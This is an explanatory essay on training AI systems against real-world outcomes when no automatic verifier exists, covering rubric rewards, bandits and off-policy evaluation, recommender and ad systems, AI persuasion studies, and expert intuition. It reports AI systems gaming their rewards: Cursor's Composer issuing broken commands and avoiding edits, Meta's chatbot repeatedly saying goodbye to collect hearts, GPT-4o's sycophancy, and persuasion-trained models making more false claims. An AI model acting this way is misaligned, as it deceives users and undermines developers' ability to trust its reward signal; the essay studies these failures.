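Yu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary RLVR on three collections of training questions. Averaged across 15 tests, the method scored 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points higher. These gains are modest, and all the tasks already had some checkable content.

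Rubrics can also provide a graded score where a simple check gives only a pass or a fail. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when they all get the same reward. If a policy succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts, all the attempts in a group of eight will fail 43 per cent of the time. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that rewrites questions to find relevant documents.

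Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. They combined the judge's score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. With this combined reward, 44 per cent of groups contained differences to learn from, compared with 6.5 per cent with a pass-or-fail reward. Search results improved by up to about 6 per cent.

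The researchers work at the investment company Vanguard and had financial services in mind, but they ran the experiment on a public collection of general questions with known answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a rubric can add detail to an existing check, but much weaker evidence that a hundred expert judgements could replace the check in a field without known answers.

Some goals are hard to turn into numbers. frmsaul (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that AI safety researchers can measure how well a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards, but that it is harder to measure whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

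### When verification beats imitation

Where no good judge exists, developers can train a model to imitate people who are good at the task. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) shows when this is worse than training with verification. In the paper's setup, a model has up to *H* tokens to solve a problem and earns a higher reward the sooner it reaches a correct solution. An imitator learns from *n* correct solutions by an expert, while a model trained with verification learns from *n* of its own attempts, each marked for correctness.

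With a token budget of *H* and *n* examples, the imitator falls short of the best achievable reward by at least on the order of *H*/√*n* in the worst case. With verification, the shortfall is at most on the order of *H*/*n*. If *H* and *n* are both 10,000, these expressions equal 100 and 1, ignoring constant factors. The advantage of verification therefore grows roughly as √*H* when the number of examples grows in proportion to the token budget.

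The result depends on two properties of the original model. The model must solve the same problem in many different ways, because an imitator then uses some of its training to copy irrelevant differences in length and style. Imitation can work well when the solutions are all much alike. The model must also have a reasonable chance of producing an attempt better than its own average, or verification will have nothing better to reinforce. Setlur and colleagues found both properties in common language models, and verification did better than imitation in their experiments on mathematics problems.

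A model that writes negotiation offers might well have both properties, since it can make an offer in many ways, some better than others. But the theorem assumes that the marks measure correctness. It gives developers a reason to look for a good evaluator of negotiations, but does not show that training against a poor one would be better than imitating skilled negotiators.

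## Clicks, sales and user ratings as evaluators

Recommendation and advertising systems learn from *outcome metrics*, measured real-world results used as scores. For example, a video site can show a video and record whether the viewer watches it, even though nobody can simulate its viewers accurately and no program can check whether a recommendation was good. The site also can't replay the same moment with the same viewer and a different video, but it can partly make up for this by showing different videos to thousands of similar viewers.

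### The contextual bandit

Suppose a news site has room for one story at the top of its front page. Each time a reader arrives, the system goes through four steps.

1. It looks up what it knows about the reader and the available stories.
2. It chooses a story, using the results so far.
3. It records a 1 if the reader clicks and a 0 if not.
4. It updates its estimates of which readers click on which stories.

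This is a *contextual bandit*, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Each story is like a slot machine with an unknown payout rate, and the context is the information about the reader and the stories. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, stress that the system gets no feedback on the stories it didn't choose. A chess program can go back and try another move, but a news site can't find out whether the same reader would have clicked on a different story.

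The system therefore has to show some stories partly to learn about them. The simplest rule is to show a random story a small fraction of the time. Li and colleagues instead add a margin of uncertainty to each story's estimated click rate and show the story with the highest total. If an established story has an estimated rate of 4 per cent, plus or minus 0.4 points, and a new story has 3 per cent, plus or minus 2, their totals are 4.4 and 5, so the system shows the new story. The new story's margin shrinks as readers respond, so it soon loses its place unless they click on it. On more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, this method got 12.5 per cent more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the context.

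### Scoring a new policy on old logs

Trying every new policy on real readers would be slow and would annoy some of them, so developers first estimate its results from the logs of an old policy. The difficulty is that the logs reflect the old policy's choices. *Inverse propensity weighting* corrects for this by weighting each recorded response. The weight is the probability that the new policy would show that item to that reader, divided by the probability that the old policy would. With *n* records, the estimate is

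(1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ · π(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / β(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is the response of reader *x*ᵢ to item *a*ᵢ, π is the new policy and β is the old one.

Suppose the old policy showed every reader a politics story 80 per cent of the time and a sports story the other 20 per cent. The new policy would, 90 per cent of the time, show the sports story to sports fans and the politics story to other readers. The log covers 10,000 *impressions*, or showings of a story, half of them to sports fans.

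| Reader and story | Impressions | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan, politics | 4,000 | 40 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 | 5 |
| Fan, sports | 1,000 | 50 | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | 225 |
| Other, politics | 4,000 | 120 | 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 | 135 |
| Other, sports | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 | 5 |

The old policy got 220 clicks, a rate of 2.2 per cent. The weighted total is 370, so the new policy, which has not yet served any readers, should get about 3.7 per cent.

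The method can't work if the old policy never showed fans the sports story, because there would be no responses to weight. It is also unreliable for choices that the old policy rarely made. Each fan's click on the sports story counts 4.5 times, so ten extra clicks by chance would add 0.45 percentage points to the estimate. Developers often cap the weights, which reduces the noise but introduces a small systematic error.

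### How many impressions a small gain takes

The final test is usually live. In an *A/B test*, a company assigns people at random to the old or new version and compares the results. Suppose that 1 per cent of impressions lead to a click, and that a new policy improves this by 5 per cent, to 1.05 per cent. The number of impressions needed for each version is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

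where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two click rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. The answer is about 637,000 impressions per version.

Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many impressions, or 2.5 million. If one click in 50 leads to a sale, detecting a 5 per cent rise in sales per impression takes about 32 million impressions per version. Developers who want to increase sales therefore often train on clicks.

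### YouTube's recommender and Meta's advertisements

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement-learning system that chose from millions of YouTube videos. The researchers did not consider it feasible to simulate viewers realistically, so the system learned from logs. Several other recommenders had contributed to those logs, and a network had to estimate how likely they had been to show each video.

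Without a correction, such a learner tends to copy the old system's habits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation by Chen and colleagues with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old policy showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. An uncorrected learner chooses each item in proportion to its value times how often the old policy showed it, so it chooses the best item less than 5 per cent of the time. With the correction, the learner learned to choose the best item every time.

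On the live site, the correction alone did not significantly change viewing time, although people watched 0.53 per cent more videos. A second version, which accounted for the site showing many videos at once, increased viewing time by 0.85 per cent. When the researchers raised the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52 per cent. They suggest that with a higher cap, a policy can overfit to a few logged choices that happened to do well.

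Meta used click data to train a language model that writes new advertisements instead of choosing among existing ones. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on old advertisements that differed only in their wording, to predict which wording had the higher click rate. They then trained a small Llama model to write text with a high predicted score, with penalties for length and for moving too far from the original model.

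The live trial ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 American advertisers. Some had a writing tool with the new model, and the others had one with a model trained only to imitate selected examples. The new model raised the click rate from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent, a relative gain of 6.7 per cent. The reported standard error implies a range for the relative gain from under 1 per cent to about 13 per cent, so the trial provides reasonable evidence that the training helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

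Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which were too sparse to give a steady signal. They trained the model on a single batch of old results, so it did not learn from people's responses to its own text.

### Shorter loops and automated experiments

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does train on responses to its model's own output. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

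0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above one quarter.

Releasing an updated model and collecting the next batch of responses takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and users mainly benefited from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions.

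Language models now do much of the experimenting on YouTube's recommender. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that proposes changes to the recommender's code and tests them on recorded data, and a second that selects candidates for A/B tests. Both agents use the results of earlier tests. The process resembles AlphaEvolve, except that the final score comes from viewers' behaviour. It runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, whereas engineers run about one to ten.

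One change to the network's structure raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.06 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.11. A later refinement raised the metric for one part of the site by 0.12 per cent but had no detectable effect on YouTube as a whole, so it may only have moved viewing there from other parts of the site.

In one case, the agents tuned four settings of the recommender's reward using live tests and no offline score. In two weeks, they found values that improved both the local and the YouTube-wide metric, which engineers had failed to do in several months. This is direct evidence that a search can succeed without a simulator or automatic verifier, although this one involved only four numbers and a very large audience.

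Other companies have built similar systems. *MLE Agents* (2026) reports that agents' changes to a search-ranking model raised the number of searches by 0.23 per cent in a live test. People control the live tests in that system and in *AutoLR* (2026), where engineers choose which of the system's candidates to show real users.

### When the metric departs from the goal

Clicks and similar metrics accurately record what people did, but they can be poor measures of what a company or its users want. GitHub first designed its coding assistant, Copilot, to get as many of its suggestions accepted as possible. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company also began to measure how much of the accepted text programmers kept. Watch time can favour long videos, which may collect more minutes than better short ones. The Chinese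 video company Kuaishou therefore adjusts its reward for video length, according to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025).

A model can also exploit faults in how developers turn responses into rewards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two cases from Cursor's coding agent, Composer. The training system discarded attempts with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue a broken command on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and fixed this by changing the reward.

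The most important results, such as whether a new user keeps using a service, may take weeks to arrive, so developers look for an early response that predicts them. For Meta's chatbot, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Users whose share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

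In an A/B test, a low weight on hearts raised the number of hearts users gave by 9.7 per cent, and a higher weight raised it by 28 per cent. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 per cent of replies, so even with a million prompts per version, the smaller gain could have been from under 1 to nearly 19 per cent. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 per cent with the low weight and 16 per cent with the higher one.

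The chatbot had also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. With the higher weight, the share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still writing to it. Hearts had predicted continued use when no model was being trained to get them, but hearts received for ending conversations may not bring people back and could easily drive them away.

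### Twitter's ranking and users' stated preferences

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between engagement and satisfaction by surveying 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order without being told which feed each came from.

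Overall, people liked the engagement-based selection slightly more than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking. Engagement was therefore a fair guide to what people wanted to see in general, but a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted to see.

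Milli and colleagues then reordered about twenty tweets for each person by whether that person wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and partisanship. But hostility fell mainly because the new order contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore satisfy them more without exposing them to fairer political debate.

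The audit captured people's feeds at one point in time, after the ranking had influenced which accounts they followed and what authors chose to write. Such influence is a problem for any outcome metric. If months of angry posts make a reader like them more, the reader will click on more of them and may also rate them higher in a survey. Both measures would then rise because the system had changed the reader's preferences. The size of this effect is unclear, since experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant change in political polarization.

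### User ratings and ChatGPT's sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update caused the model to flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions. One of its changes was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that several changes together weakened the model's main training reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Because OpenAI released these changes together, the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

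In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the updated model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded positively. It began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

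The new reward and the A/B test both relied heavily on users' immediate approval, so the test was poorly suited to detecting answers that pleased people but served them badly. An independent check, even one run on real users, has to measure something other than immediate approval, such as expert judgement or how users fare later.

### Single choices and long plans

Real outcomes can replace an automatic verifier when people's responses are fast, numerous and separable. Responses are separable when developers can tell which choice led to which response, and when one person's response doesn't depend on what other people received. Clicks on news stories come close to meeting all these conditions. Clicks on advertisements are less separable because advertisements compete for the same people's attention. In Meta's trial, one group of advertisers may have gained some of its clicks at the expense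 of the other group.

Recommending the wrong existing item also usually does little harm. It wastes a few moments of a viewer's time, and the system can try again with the next viewer. In a long plan, by contrast, many choices affect one another, and the result may depend on all of them. If a plan involves 20 decisions with two options each, and the old policy chose at random, only about one logged attempt in a million would match a given plan. Inverse propensity weighting would give that attempt a weight of about a million.

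The weight is so large because it is the product of the ratios for every decision, as in the formula in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026). YouTube's 2018 system avoided this by using the ratio for the current choice and ignoring those for later ones, which introduced some error. It also counted rewards over only 4 to 10 hours, whereas a business strategy can take years to succeed or fail.

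A live test avoids these weights but needs many attempts. If a sales team wins 30 per cent of the contracts it negotiates, detecting a 5 per cent relative improvement takes nearly 15,000 negotiations for each version of its strategy. The team could test parts of the strategy, such as the wording of its first email, on far more people, but the wording that gets the most replies might not win the most contracts.

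Even when the final result is clear, it gives little information about individual steps. When Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model, it found that one invalid command among hundreds had very little effect on the final reward. The developers added a hint at the point of the error and trained the model to correct that step. They could do this because the software reported the error immediately, whereas a negotiator who concedes too much in the second month may never learn that this was the mistake.

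## Persuasion as a trainable objective

A single persuasive conversation is much easier to score than a long negotiation because it takes only a few minutes, and a researcher can then ask whether the other person has changed their mind. Persuasion is also a good test of the claim that social skills have no evaluator, since it is a standard example of a skill that supposedly lacks one. Researchers have measured how persuasive language models are in tests with tens of thousands of people, and in one study they used the measurements to make the models more persuasive.

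### How researchers measure a change of opinion

Suppose people rate their agreement with building more nuclear power stations from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign half of them to talk to a model that argues for the policy, and the other half, the control group, to talk to a model about something unrelated. Both groups average 50 beforehand. Afterwards the first group averages 61 and the control group 51. The control group's average rose by a point without any persuasion, so the effect is 10 points rather than 11. Researchers can ask both groups again weeks later to measure how much of the effect lasts.

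As in A/B tests, smaller differences take many more people to detect. If opinions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's first answers, detecting a 10-point difference between two persuaders takes about 63 conversations per persuader, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 6,300. At 14 minutes per conversation and £12 an hour, the larger test would cost about £35,000 in payments to participants. That is far more than a software test costs, but a political campaign or an AI company could easily afford it.

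### Model size, prompts and a reward model for persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They varied the models and their instructions to find out what affected persuasion. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points.

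| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Choosing open models' replies with a reward model | 2.3 |
| Choosing commercial models' replies with a reward model | 0.6 |

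Further training by a model's developer could matter more than any of these. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size.

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers measured these gains on new participants, so the gains are direct evidence that a score learned from past changes of opinion can guide a search towards more persuasive replies.

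Imitation may have failed because how much someone's opinion changes depends partly on the listener. The researchers trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but some of the people in them would probably have changed their opinions a lot whatever the model said. The reward model avoids much of this problem because it compares several replies to the same person.

However, the experiment used only light optimization. Choosing the best of 12 replies moves a policy by at most about 1.6 nats per reply, and the researchers did not retrain the reward model on the conversations it helped produce. So the results don't establish how much persuasion could increase over thousands of training steps, or when overoptimization would begin.

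### The loss of accuracy

The more persuasive models also made more false claims. A fact-checking model rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Using the reward model with open models lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points. The model made 22 checkable claims per conversation in these combinations, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate.

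The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasion much better, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong.

A score based on opinion change does little to discourage false claims, because listeners rarely notice them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had made things up. Developers could subtract a penalty for each false claim. The automatic fact-checker in the 2025 study agreed fairly closely with professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), so it might be good enough to start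 with, although a model trained against it could learn to make false claims that the checker misses.

### AI against paid and professional persuaders

A quiz with right and wrong answers lets researchers measure what people choose as well as what they say they believe. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for steering them towards an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9 per cent with a human persuader. When the assigned answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 per cent.

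Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about a point with each further question. Most of the decline came when it argued for wrong answers, which suggests that people learned to distrust it. A model's score in a first conversation may therefore overstate its influence on somebody who talks to it regularly. Overall, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than people.

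Conspiracy theories are a harder test because people who believe them have a reputation for resisting evidence. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in a wide range of these theories. Later work by Costello and others found that language models can also persuade people to believe them.

In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested frontier models against much stronger human opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. The researchers had told the models to use information but had not trained them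 for persuasion.

Much of the AI's lead came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it and studied their earlier results. Speech also limits how many words the AI can deliver, but *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with AI shifted opinions significantly in every version tested.

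The AI was also better than humans at persuading people to give small sums of real money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

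### Simulated audiences

Researchers can also replace the listener with a language model, which costs little, can be reset, and can provide a score during the conversation. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a simulated listener's beliefs after each turn from the model's internal probabilities, and rewards the persuader for changing them. Surveying a real person at the end of a conversation gives much less information about which reply changed their beliefs.

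The best evidence for simulated audiences comes from using them to predict the results of past experiments. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* compares GPT-4's simulated answers with 469 effects from 70 American survey experiments. The predicted and real effects were strongly correlated (r = 0.85 in an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects, but a search can still work if the simulation ranks messages correctly. The correlation was lower for megastudies, which test many interventions at once. This is worrying because a search also has to choose among many alternatives with the same aim.

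A simulated audience can give realistic answers and still be wrong about what persuades people. Suppose real opinions average 60 in a control group and 63 in a group that received a message. A simulator that gives 61 for both groups is within two points of each average but misses the three-point effect. One that gives 70 and 73 is ten points too high for both groups but gets the effect right.

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found this problem in data on how 59,508 people in 62 countries responded to climate messages. Three small language models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the effect estimates less accurate in eight of nine cases. In the models' predictions,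 people's actions also followed their beliefs much more closely than they really do.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on single arguments from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and acknowledge replies that change their mind. The models judged whether each reply had succeeded. Half had, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the models were right 54 to 59 per cent of the time. People responded well to replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. A model trained to persuade such a judge could learn to repeat people's own words back to them.

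The models also agreed with one another much more than with people. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), small models trained to persuade one language model also became better at persuading others. They had therefore learned more than one listener's quirks, but given the agreement among models, they may have learned quirks that language models share.

### Training to win customers, voters and followers

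In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models against simulated audiences and then tested one of them on people. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between two messages, and the model trained on the one that most of them preferred. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

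Real people preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent). The simulated audience had preferred them 55.9 per cent of the time. The match is encouraging, but it covers one model and one task, and the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy.

Training also made the models less truthful in most cases, despite instructions to stick to the facts. The largest change was in one model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. In campaign statements, the share rose from 5.7 to 7.2 per cent for the first model and from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent for the second. The share of misleading sales pitches rose by only a few per thousand, and some of that rise may be noise. The results are good evidence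 that training for an audience's approval doesn't keep a model truthful, but they don't show that it always makes a model less truthful.

### What a change of opinion leaves out

On one reading of this evidence, persuasion already has a usable score. Researchers can collect it within minutes from thousands of people at once, and a reward model trained on it has made models more persuasive to new people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the 2026 study, has a policy that prevents the researchers from sharing most of the transcripts, partly because others could use transcripts labelled with changes of opinion to train persuasive models.

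The opposing reading is that short conversations on one topic, with people who have agreed to take part, are weak evidence of an ability to win an election or change an institution. One reason is that the effects fade. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their 2026 participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

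Changing opinions may also require different methods from getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points in the larger of two experiments. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Across the strategies, the correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was only 0.18. With so few strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the experiment doesn't rule out a strong link. But it does show that one of the best strategies for one goal can be a poor choice for the other.

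Opinions about well-known candidates may be harder to change than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 American election, a six-minute conversation with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. In The Spokesman-Review, the disinformation researcher Ethan Porter predicts that campaigns will find it very hard to get voters to talk to their chatbots outside experiments. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports an estimate that persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, but adds that traditional methods are currently easier to scale.

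At least one social skill, persuasion, has an evaluator that developers can train models on. But the score measures how much a model changes opinions in ten minutes, and nobody has shown that a model trained to do this would also be better at winning votes months later. Political success also involves other skills, such as bargaining with allies, which Cicero had to do in Diplomacy.

Researchers could test the link by training one model on immediate changes of opinion and another on what people believe or do three months later. If both models were equally good at changing later behaviour, the immediate score would be an adequate substitute for the delayed one. Researchers could also give opposing sides equally capable models and let people talk to both over several weeks, since real campaigns have rivals who respond.

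The most informative test would take place during an election. A campaign could offer its chatbot to a random half of a list of voters and compare turnout in the two halves, including people who ignored the offer. If a fifth of those offered the chatbot used it and it raised their turnout by two percentage points, turnout in the two halves would differ by 0.4 points. Detecting that would take about 245,000 voters in each half, which is feasible in a large election. Institutions are harder to study because there are fewer of them, but researchers could randomize which of several hundred local councils receive AI-assisted lobbying on similar proposals and then compare the councils' votes.

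## Slow and misleading feedback for people and machines

Human campaigners also wait years for an election result, and they fight too few elections to test many ideas. If scarce feedback keeps AI from learning strategy, it should limit people too. Psychologists have studied when experience makes people skilled rather than just confident, and their findings help show how good an AI system would have to be to match an expert.

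### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and *wicked* if the feedback is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) repeats his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting, where a meteorologist who predicts rain for tomorrow learns the next day whether the forecast was right.

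Hogarth illustrated a wicked environment with a story from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. An early twentieth-century doctor often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and the patients did fall ill, because he was infecting them by not washing his hands between patients.

This doctor had plenty of feedback, and his predictions would have passed a statistical test of accuracy. More practice would only have made him more confident. A business can make the same mistake with software that predicts which customers will leave. If it gives those customers worse service, they leave, and the prediction looks correct. Both the doctor and the business could detect the mistake by acting on a random half of the predictions and comparing the outcomes with those of the other half, as in an A/B test.

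In 2015, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer restated the distinction in a paper whose abstract Brooker (2019) quotes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*. They call an environment kind if the setting in which somebody acquires information closely matches the setting in which they use it, and wicked if it doesn't. On this definition, the same feedback can be kind for one purpose and wicked for another. For example, hearts may have stopped predicting continued use of Meta's chatbot once it had learned to get them by saying goodbye.

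### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposite views of experts. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman had studied the errors of confident professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable link to what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Feeling certain is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

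Chess offers both valid cues and enough practice to learn them. Masters put in about 10,000 hours and learn to recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Uncertain environments can also have valid cues. Kahneman and Klein include warfare and poker among these, because better moves reliably improve the chance of success even though they sometimes fail. If they are right, strategy is learnable in principle, but few people fight enough wars to learn it by practice.

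Skill can also vary within a single job. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rainfall than hail, and auditors who are good at judging unpaid bills may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein add that financial and intelligence analysts often get good feedback on their short-term judgements but very little on their long-term ones, which can make them overconfident about the long term.

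Political prediction is the standard example of expertise that fails. Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and published the results in 2005. The experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task itself is impossible because large historical developments are too complex. They say much the same about picking stocks, because if public information could predict a share's rise, traders would already have bid up its price.

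Researchers in medicine and psychology have often compared experts with simple statistical formulas. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 such studies, and Kahneman and Klein summarize the results. The formulas, though often wrong themselves, were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and neither was more accurate in 65.

One reason is that people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test results. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated their judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula applies the same rule every time.

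This is encouraging for AI in fields where cues are weak, but such a formula needs a measurable result, many similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A bank predicting which loans will default has all three, while a company considering a merger usually has none of them.

### Why 620 decisions are hard to come by

Suppose that an executive's major decisions succeed 55 per cent of the time, in a field where chance alone would give 50 per cent. The number of decisions needed to distinguish this record from luck is about

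(1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 620.

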